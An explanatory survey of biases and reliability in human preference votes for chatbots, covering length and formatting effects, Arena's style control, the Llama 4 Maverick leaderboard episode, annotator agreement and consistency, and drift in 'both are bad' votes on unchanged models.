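The preference for longer answers also varies with language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, human annotators chose the longer answer most often in Hindi, where they did so in 85.6% of judgments about relevance. Some judge models favour length even more than people do, and others slightly less.

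### Bold text, headings and vocabulary

The most detailed recent measurements of formatting come from Compar:IA, a public voting site run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on French-language conversations with 116 models. They reconstructed the text each voter had seen when voting and counted its formatting. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

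| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting held equal | With length and language also held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Most of the effects shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have headings, lists and bold text. The effects of features that usually appear together can't be fully separated using the votes, and the final figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Length itself raised the odds by 8.3%.

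Bold text affected votes much less in conversations of several turns, possibly because people who keep talking to the models read more closely. But these people chose to continue, so they may differ from other voters in other ways.

Varied vocabulary had a larger effect than any kind of formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, which hardly depends on an answer's length. One standard deviation more variety raised an answer's odds of being preferred by 16.8%, and the effect was about as strong in longer conversations. It is unclear whether this is a bias. A varied vocabulary might only sound intelligent, but an answer that repeats itself less may also contain more information.

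### Warmth, confidence and flattery

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported how an answer's tone related to its chance of winning. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena's *sentiment control*, a later copy of the same post, attributes this to requests such as "Roast me".

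The 64% probably overstates the effect of cheerfulness, because the most cheerful models may have been popular for other reasons. Caoui's estimates, which account for the model, the prompt and other features of style, imply that for a voter with average tastes, a positive answer would beat a neutral one only 51% of the time. A negative answer would win about 42% of the time. Voters seem to dislike a critical tone more than they like a friendly one, which could penalise a model for telling users that their plan is bad.

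Caoui also used a language model to label answers as assertive, tentative or neutral. Against neutral answers, tentative ones would win about 45% of the time and assertive ones about 49%. Voters therefore penalise hesitation but don't reward confidence. The penalty is a bias when the hesitation is warranted, since "this might help" is more useful than a false promise. But Caoui's tentative category also includes answers containing "I don't know", and a user has good reason to prefer a rival answer that provides the information.

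The effect of flattery is harder to measure because Caoui's positive category includes both praise for the user, such as "insightful question", and other favourable language. Praising the user could have a larger or smaller effect than a positive tone in general. Positive answers rose from 12% of the total in mid-2024 to 18% in mid-2025. Over the same period, the average answer grew from 563 tokens to 995, and the average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. Developers may have trained their models towards what voters reward, but the later sample also contained different models and different prompts.

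### Position, speed and unchecked facts

The side of the screen on which an answer appears makes little difference in ordinary comparisons. On Compar:IA, the model labelled A won 49.94% of decisive votes, which is indistinguishable from half. In Caoui's English-language Arena votes, the right-hand answer won 50.7%. That small tilt is unlikely to be chance, but it would give a model that always appeared on the right only about 5 extra points, and the random order prevents any model from always appearing there.

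Besides the left-hand bias in its converted one-model chats, Arena found that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both. LMArena had seen a similar effect in votes from 2025, when Gemini models did better in follow-up turns if the earlier winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. Part of this advantage may reflect real quality, because a model may continue more smoothly from text that resembles its own.

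The evidence conflicts on whether people prefer faster answers. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French site, warns that people may find a faster answer more fluent or reliable. But Scale AI measured loading times and found that users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Caoui found that voters liked reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, less than their test scores would predict, and suggested that slowness was the reason. The Arena data don't record response times, so Scale AI's result is more direct evidence, though slow models may differ from fast ones in ways that its calculation didn't capture.

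Voters don't want factual errors, but they fail to notice them and give too much credit to answers that look well supported. Anthropic's workers, for example, favoured answers with dead web links. Some errors are much easier to check than others, as two of LMArena's own examples of tone show. One answer deals with a riddle about a girl with three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. It says the girl has seven sisters, but a minute's thought shows that she has one. Another answer names James Dean as the owner of a Doberman called Kirk and supports this with anecdotes, emojis and a list of books. A voter would have to leave the site to check this. The paper on the French site adds that some users may not read both answers carefully.

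Accuracy affects votes less when errors go unchecked, but voters still reward knowledge. In Caoui's estimates, a model that scores ten percentage points higher on knowledge tests would win about 59% of the time against an otherwise similar model, and the benefit appears for every kind of prompt.

### How style control works

If voters favour longer answers by a steady amount, a statistician can estimate that amount and subtract it. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, introduced this correction in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for length and for the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages:

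chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's strength − B's strength + style effect))

style effect = 0.249 × length difference + 0.031 × list difference + 0.024 × heading difference + 0.019 × bold difference

Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers. For length, it is:

length difference = (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The software then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the four coefficients comparable. It estimates the coefficients and all the models' strengths together. The published rating uses only the strengths, so it predicts how often one model would beat another if their answers didn't differ in these four features.

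Suppose models A and B are equally useful, but A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A will win about 56% of the votes and lead by 43 points in an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking. Across the whole dataset, however, every model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one, which makes it possible to estimate how much length affects the votes. Adjusting the ranking for that effect removes A's lead. If each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the calculation could not separate the effect of length from the quality of the model.

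LMArena repeated the calculation in April 2025 with extra terms for emoji and the five tones, a version it called sentiment control.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | LMArena, 2025 | Rating points per standard deviation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 3 |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 | – |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 | – |
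| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 | – |

Length dominates in both years. When LMSYS left it out, the coefficient rose from 0.031 to 0.111 for lists and from 0.019 to 0.056 for bold text, so formatting was partly a proxy for length, as in the French data. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a separate voting site, gives length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394 for two stages of its data. Both estimates are imprecise, and Arena's 2024 length coefficient lies within the confidence interval of each. LMArena also found that its style coefficients were fairly stable over time in votes up to July 2025.

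These corrections are small for a single vote but can move a model a long way in a crowded ranking:

| Model | Ranking | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | LMSYS, 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LMSYS, 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | LMSYS, 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scale AI, 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Scale AI, 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025 version) | Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | 24 |
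| GPT-5.3 | Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026 | 45 | 27 |

The three rankings correct for somewhat different things. LMSYS corrected for its four features, Scale AI corrected for length, formatting and loading time, and the French figures are corrected only for formatting. When Zilinskas and colleagues also corrected for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

Correcting for formatting clearly helps in one case from Scale AI's results. OpenAI's o3 often gave its answers in plain text, without the markup that chat software turns into headings and bold type. It ranked ninth before any correction and fifth after a correction for formatting alone. A developer could get formatted answers with one line of instructions, so it would be odd to count the missing formatting against the model's reasoning.

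Style control became the default view of Arena's leaderboard in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*, so the November 2026 standings presumably include it. But in August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary formula for its ranking of models that search the web, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

### Whether the correction removes real quality

A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers, and the explanation may be what the user wanted. Votes for such answers raise the length coefficient, and the correction then takes points from every model that writes long answers, including those whose answers are long because they are thorough. LMSYS raised this problem, using step-by-step reasoning as its example, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Caoui likewise warns that the length estimate probably mixes a preference for long answers with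 a preference for complete ones.

The best argument for style control is that the uncorrected ranking has a worse fault, because a developer can gain points by padding answers and adding bold type, which takes little effort and doesn't help users. With style control, extra length improves a rating only if it wins more votes than length normally does. This is a good reason to use style control to guard against padding and needless formatting, but it doesn't make the corrected rating a measure of substance.

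Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with independent tests of ability and didn't find that the correction brought the ranking closer to them. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side. That seems right, because the ordinary ranking predicts which model people will choose given the answers as written, while the corrected one predicts which they would choose if the answers looked more alike. A large difference between a model's two ranks suggests that its position depends on presentation, or on something that accompanies it.

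A stronger test would show voters the same content in two styles, chosen at random. If they preferred the longer version even when it added no information, that would be a bias.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick, but LMArena's leaderboard listed a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its rules for developers.

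The experimental version had many of the features that voters reward. Of all the Meta models in Caoui's data, it wrote the longest answers, used tables most, and had the simplest vocabulary and the most positive tone. When LMArena introduced sentiment control in the same month, LMArena singled out two models for falling in rank, the experimental version and Grok-3. Claude 3.7, whose tone was more subdued, rose.

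Correcting for style doesn't seem to remove the whole difference between the two versions. In Caoui's estimates, which hold length, formatting, wording and tone equal, voters still preferred the experimental version to the public one. Meta's tuning may have improved the answers in some real way, or it may have fitted them to tastes that nobody had measured. A correction can only remove features that someone has measured, so a model trained directly on people's votes can always learn others.

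### Who the annotators are

Chiang and colleagues describe Arena's voters as a diverse user base. Caoui describes them as researchers, engineers and enthusiasts who take up new technology early, and suggests that they may notice differences in quality and formatting that most people would miss. Neither description comes from a survey, but the prompts partly support Caoui's. Maths and coding made up 25% of English-language comparisons on Arena in mid-2024 and 17% in mid-2025. In ChatGPT conversations, their share fell from 12% to 5% between 2024 and 2025. Arena's prompts were otherwise broadly similar to ChatGPT's. Requests for information, writing and practical advice were the most common in both.

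English's share on Arena has also fallen, from 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 to 53% of Caoui's comparisons.

Scale AI knows more about its voters, because they have to register and may hold only one account. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Most are casual users, and around 60% have made three comparisons or fewer. They don't represent the general population, but they compare answers during conversations they were already having, whereas many of Arena's visitors may come to test the models.

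Anyone can also vote dishonestly to promote a particular model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examines this risk.

Who the voters are probably matters more for style than for substance. Caoui found that the value voters placed on a model's abilities varied more between prompts than between voters, while the value they placed on formatting, readability and tone varied more between voters. If Arena replaced its programmers with retired teachers who asked the same questions, the new voters would probably still favour the more capable models but might feel quite differently about bold type and emojis.

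## How far annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Two people can prefer different answers to the same prompt for several reasons that look the same in their votes. One of them may have skimmed the text and missed an error. Both may have read carefully but wanted different things, such as a short recipe or one with every step explained. Or neither may have had a preference until they were asked to vote, and each chose based on whichever difference they happened to notice.

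The cause of a disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Collecting more votes will average out random carelessness but won't remove a difference in taste. If people form their preferences only when asked, the wording and layout of the question can push many of them the same way. Asking the same person again is a useful check, since someone with a settled taste should usually repeat the choice.

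### Agreement between annotators

To check the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. Two experts, both graduate students at UC Berkeley, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
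|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Arena voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Arena voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Arena voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Arena voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues call this high agreement. However, everyone picked GPT-4-Turbo most of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. The last column estimates how often two people would agree if each picked GPT-4-Turbo at their actual rate but independently of the other. The estimate is rough because it ignores ties, but most of the observed agreement rates are not far above it. Each observed rate also comes from at most 160 comparisons and could easily be off by six points.

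Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no right answer, and the extra disagreement between experts and voters to voters' mistakes. Mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1 on the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons.

Agreement figures also depend heavily on ties. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. For the remaining five, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In 63% of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), whose annotators compared research ideas, two people gave exactly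 the same verdict only 44% of the time but picked opposite winners only 10% of the time, so one could report either 44% or 90% agreement from the same votes.

The largest of these datasets is MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

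The groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order, because most of the differences cancelled out. Jha warns that this is not very reassuring. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, or about 13 rating points for a model that wins half its comparisons. That is more than the seven points between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. Jha estimates that a shift of this size had a 28% chance of changing the order of six models, would have an 86% chance with ten models spread over the same range, and would be almost certain to change the order with twenty. The estimates for longer rankings extrapolate from six models, but the reasoning seems sound.

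### Asking the same people again

Most preference datasets never show the same comparison to the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants judge pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices.

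On retest, annotators preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%), a test–retest disagreement of 32%. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

These samples are tiny. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% interval for the overall figure runs from 57% to 77%, and the real uncertainty is larger because there were only ten people. A gap as wide as the one between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six. But the gap is in the expected direction, and the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their experiments. This makes Anthropic's 2022 decision to drop the weakest preferences look reasonable.

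Annotators would agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had a settled preference on every pair but reported it correctly only 80% of the time. Both reports would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Two different people with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree only 68% of the time. So disagreement between annotators is evidence of different tastes only if they disagree with each other more often than with themselves.

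People seem more consistent when they judge similarity. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rated three pairs a second time, with the answers in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeated ratings on each dimension, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none changed by more than one point. The annotators agreed less with each other, especially about meaning, where alpha was only 0.33. This suggests that each annotator applied a steady standard, but that the standards differed between annotators.

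These two results don't show that similarity is easier to judge than preference, because Qiu and colleagues repeated the pairs within one session, when people could still remember their ratings, and moving one point on a scale is a smaller change than switching sides. But other evidence also suggests that preferences are unsteady. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified people gave inconsistent and intransitive preferences when they compared complex, high-quality answers.

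### Whether there was a preference to record

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment on choice blindness in which 50 people chose between pairs of answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

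This is good evidence that people can make up reasons for a choice afterwards, which is another reason to be wary of the explanations in Nvidia's data. It is weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary, because the page showed only one answer, and participants may have forgotten the other or trusted what they were told. Some explanations fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen.

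Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make a broader argument. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Their argument has four premises:

1. A judgment tells us about a preference only if the annotator has one and the task records it properly.
2. People often answer without holding an opinion, or form one from whatever the question brings to mind.
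3. A genuine preference should stay the same when someone asks for it again in an equivalent way.
4. In two widely used datasets, annotators often fail this test.

They conclude that developers should find out whether judgments reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

Decades of research support the second premise. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In experiments, people chose differently depending on whether they read about a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering such questions, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with judgments about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

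For the third premise, they propose four measures. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items on which a person gives the same verdict, or one minus test–retest disagreement. Framing consistency is the same share when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and order consistency is the share when the two answers swap places. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value. None of these measures can show that one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "comforting".

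Low consistency doesn't prove that a preference is missing, either. A person who picks A 75% of the time will repeat the same choice only 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a person with no preference, and it takes many repeats to tell the two apart. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such a lean can be a real preference, so the third premise holds only for fairly strong preferences.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes partly from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified these cases by hand:

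| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed when asked | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

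These cases can't show that annotators often lack preferences. The researchers selected them because they were inconsistent, so, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, they can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in the "no preference" row because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about them. The person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been careless with the slider. A score can also move from 50 to 100 without any change in which of two answers the person prefers.

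Ghafouri and colleagues also found that when the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. But in more than half of those 136 pairs the two answers were not identical, and people may reasonably score different answers differently.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, has more cases but a different task, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that worded the same request differently, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

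Leaving out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. The analysis counted annotators as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme such as self-harm, which would also exclude those who carefully distinguished mild requests from severe ones.

The evidence suggests that some votes reflect little or no preference, but datasets without repeated items can't show how many. The ten people who judged their own ChatGPT questions twice agreed with themselves well above chance when they had a strong preference, so it seems unlikely that most pairwise votes reflect no real preference.

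### What pooling does to taste

Suppose that 60% of users always prefer model X and 40% always prefer model Y. The rating comes out the same as if every user were nearly indifferent and picked X 60% of the time:

| | 60% always pick X, 40% always pick Y | Everyone picks X 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| X's lead | 70 points | 70 points |
| Two different users agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same user repeats a choice | 100% | 52% |
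| Choices satisfied if everyone gets X | 60% | 60% |
| Choices satisfied if each user gets their usual favourite | 100% | 60% |

Agreement between users can't distinguish split tastes from near-indifference either, but asking each user the same question twice would. If tastes are split, the leaderboard's higher-ranked model is the wrong choice for two users in five, and a personal ranking would help them. A personal ranking can't do any better than the general one if everyone is nearly indifferent.

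Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated a separate model ranking for each of the 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes in a public Arena dataset covering 20 models. The correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.43 with Elo but only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the overall leaderboard is "actively misleading" for most users.

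There are too few data to support that conclusion. These users submitted 59 different prompts on average, which gives each model about six comparisons per user. Even if all its opponents' ratings were known exactly, a model's rating for one user would have an interval of about plus or minus 280 points. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points and every user had exactly average taste, random error alone would reduce the expected correlation to a little under 0.6, not far above the Elo result. Gârbacea and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation between users, but they don't remove the noise in each user's few votes.

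The Bradley–Terry result is too low for this calculation to explain, but it comes from the same votes as the Elo result. Gârbacea and colleagues think that Bradley–Terry picks up individual tastes that Elo smooths away. It seems more likely that the Bradley–Terry fit is unreliable with so few votes. For example, a model that won its only comparison has no finite best-fitting strength, so the software may give it an extreme rating.

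There is some evidence that these users really differ. A neural network given the topics and writing style of a person's prompts predicted that person's Elo ratings with 35% less error than using the average user's ratings. But the test covered only 18 people, and the researchers also used those 18 to choose the network's design, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Users who ask about different topics may also need different models even if their tastes are the same.

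Users can be grouped when each person casts too few votes to analyse individually. The statistical model in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) gives each language model an overall rating plus adjustments for voters' age, ethnicity and politics. It estimates these together, so the estimates for small groups also draw on the rest of the data. This can reveal differences between groups, but it misses differences between people of the same age, ethnicity and politics. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) instead groups Arena votes by language, task and time, which can't separate a user's taste from their inconsistency. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) keeps a single list but designs it for a population whose members want different things.

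### Estimating each annotator's reliability

*am-ELO* (2025) describes an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that gives each annotator an "ability" and estimates it together with the models' strengths:

chance that the annotator picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × (A's strength − B's strength)))

If model A is rated 100 points above model B, an annotator with an ability of 1 picks A 64% of the time, as in the ordinary formula, and one with an ability of 2 picks A 76% of the time. An annotator with an ability of 0 picks at random. One with a negative ability tends to pick the lower-rated model, and the method flags such annotators as anomalous.

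Each vote affects the ratings in proportion to the annotator's ability, so people who click at random lose most of their influence. If an annotator with negative ability stays in the calculation, their vote for A lowers A's rating. Reversing votes this way makes sense when a question has a checkable answer, because someone who keeps choosing the wrong one is probably careless or malicious.

It makes much less sense for taste, because "ability" here means agreement with the overall ranking. In the example of the split population, the method would rank X above Y and give negative abilities to the 40% who always prefer Y, even though they made no mistakes and never contradicted themselves. The formula would fit the votes equally well with Y on top and all the abilities reversed, so these users count as anomalous only because they are the minority. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*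 runs the same risk by leaving out the annotator who agreed least with the others.

Repeating comparisons would reduce this risk. Someone who disagrees with the majority but makes the same choices again probably has a minority taste, while someone who disagrees and also keeps changing their answers is probably careless or has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, and at least 15 to 20 per person, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. With 20 repeats, the estimate of a person's consistency could still be off by about 20 percentage points, which is accurate enough to catch someone clicking at random but too rough to decide how much weight to give each careful annotator.

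## Annotator drift: when the standard moves and the models do not

People who judge the same comparison twice sometimes change their minds, and most of these changes cancel out over many votes. Annotator drift is a shift in one direction over time in how people judge the same material, so it doesn't cancel out. A developer tracking votes on an unchanged model could therefore see its ratings fall only because the annotators' standards had changed.

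In 2022, Anthropic's researchers could only guess that their crowdworkers had come to expect more from a chatbot. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this idea on 1,260,967 Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became steadily more likely to reject both answers from the same two unchanged models.

### What can make verdicts drift

Chen and colleagues assume that each voter has a threshold, the lowest quality of answer that the voter will accept:

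vote is "both are bad" if the better answer's perceived quality < the voter's threshold

A voter clicks "both are bad" when both answers fall below the voter's threshold. Otherwise, ties aside, the voter picks the answer that seems better. Suppose a voter would give two answers 6 and 7 out of ten. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks the second answer. With a threshold of 8, the voter clicks "both are bad" but still thinks the second answer is better.

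Experience with better models can raise the threshold for what voters accept. Voters can also start reading more closely and notice flaws they used to miss, which lowers the quality they perceive even if their threshold stays the same. Drift can also come from new people joining the pool, tiredness, or a company revising its instructions for paid annotators.

| Source of drift | Observation that would point to it |
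|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The same people reject more of a set of saved answers, including mediocre ones without errors |
| Closer scrutiny | The same people reject more of the saved answers that contain known errors, but no more of the others |
| Changed pool of annotators | The average verdict moves, but people who stay judge as they did before |
| Fatigue within a session | Verdicts change as the session goes on and recover after a break |
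| Revised instructions | Verdicts jump on the day of the revision, except among annotators who keep the old instructions |

A higher threshold and closer reading are the hardest causes of drift to tell apart, because both make the same person harsher and a vote doesn't record the reason. Closer reading should also make people more likely to pick the better answer, so a rise in the stronger model's share of decisive votes would suggest that people are reading more closely. Replacing a judge model can cause a similar jump even if no person has changed.

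Harder prompts or a change in how a company runs its model can also look like drift. Researchers have to rule these out before they blame the annotators.

### Arena's votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues used the voting record that LMSYS released in August 2024. They counted a model as frozen if its developer offered it as a fixed, dated version (33 models) or had released its weights for anyone to download (73 models). They excluded 23 names that could refer to different versions at different times, which left 2,231 frozen pairs.

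The main analysis is a regression:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + monthly change × months since 1 May 2023

The regression gives each pair of models its own baseline, called a fixed effect, so it compares each pair only with itself. If a pair's share of "both are bad" votes goes from 10% to 16% over four months, that counts as a rise of 1.5 percentage points a month. The trend therefore can't come from better models being added and worse ones being retired.

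The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% interval about 1.4 to 2.1), which is fast given that the average share was 17.1%. From January to August 2024, the period with 92% of the votes, the share rose by 1.91 points a month.

Few model pairs stayed on the site for the whole period. Weighted by votes, the median pair's history covers only 2.1 months, so the 15-month trend combines many shorter ones. A simpler comparison supports the trend. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

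The figures for the whole site showed none of this. The models in the August 2024 votes were rated 245 points higher on average than those in the May 2023 votes, and a typical one would be expected to score about 78% against the earlier models. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, because better answers and harsher voting roughly cancelled out.

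### Whether the choice between answers drifted too

Voters rejected both answers more often, and these extra rejections replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties stayed the same. The stronger model won 66.5% of the remaining decisive votes in 2024, and the estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month.

The stronger model's unchanged share of decisive votes is some evidence that closer scrutiny is not the whole explanation, since annotators who read more closely should have picked that model more often. The evidence is weak because a rising threshold for stating a preference also changes which comparisons end in a decisive vote. Under a rising threshold, the share stays the same only if the comparisons that no longer produce a decisive vote would have split like those that still do.

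The estimate of 0.00 is also less precise than it looks. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, the stronger model's share could have risen or fallen by 1.9 percentage points. That corresponds to about 15 rating points, twice the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. Voters' choices were stable enough to keep clearly different models in order, but the order of closely rated models could still have changed.

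Voters' choices were not stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level. From December onwards, it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. If the stronger model had started with 72% of the decisive votes, a lasting 5-point fall would cut its lead from 164 rating points to 123. These early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so they may not be good evidence about voters in general. But because of them, the claim that relative verdicts held steady applies only to 2024.

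### Prompts, serving and the website

People may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. The voting record contains no prompt text, but it does include each prompt's language, whether it involved code or maths, and seven labels for difficulty. LMSYS had one language model assign the labels to all the prompts afterwards, so a label means the same thing in 2023 as in 2024. Holding these features constant barely changed the result:

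| Votes or method | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Language, code, maths and difficulty held constant | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models with downloadable weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 |
| Dated versions whose answers kept a steady length | 0.97 |
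| Only changes between major edits to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Only changes between any edits to the voting page | 1.03 |

The recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, so something important could easily be unrecorded. Chen and colleagues calculated that, under a standard assumption, unrecorded features would need 36 times the influence of the recorded ones to explain away the trend. If a complete description of the prompts could explain 10% of the variation, however, 2.7 times would be enough. The most direct test, which used prompts that many people had entered, gave a similar rise of 1.61 points a month, but with so few votes that the interval includes zero.

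A frozen model can still give different answers if the company running it changes a hidden instruction or a length limit. Answer length is a partial check for such changes. Llama 3 70B has fixed weights, but its answers grew by 5.9% a month, and only 8 of the 40 models tested kept a steady length. Rejections rose less for those eight, but the rise was still clear.

The website's voting page also changed, with 56 edits in its public code, eleven of them major. The share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at the major edits and by the same amount at 36 comparison dates, so the edits don't seem to have caused the trend.

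Two sudden jumps are harder to explain by gradually rising expectations. Rejections on frozen pairs rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and by 8.7 points on 7 August 2024, when daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. If the extra votes alone caused the August jump, the people who cast them must have clicked "both are bad" about 38 points more often than everyone else. A gap that large would be very unusual, so something about the site may have changed as well. Leaving out that last week lowers the trend to 1.56 points a month.

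Several of the strictest tests show a rise of about one point a month. That seems a safer figure to plan with, although these tests cover different models and periods and so don't prove that the main estimate is too high. At that rate, the rise would still add up to 12 points in a year.

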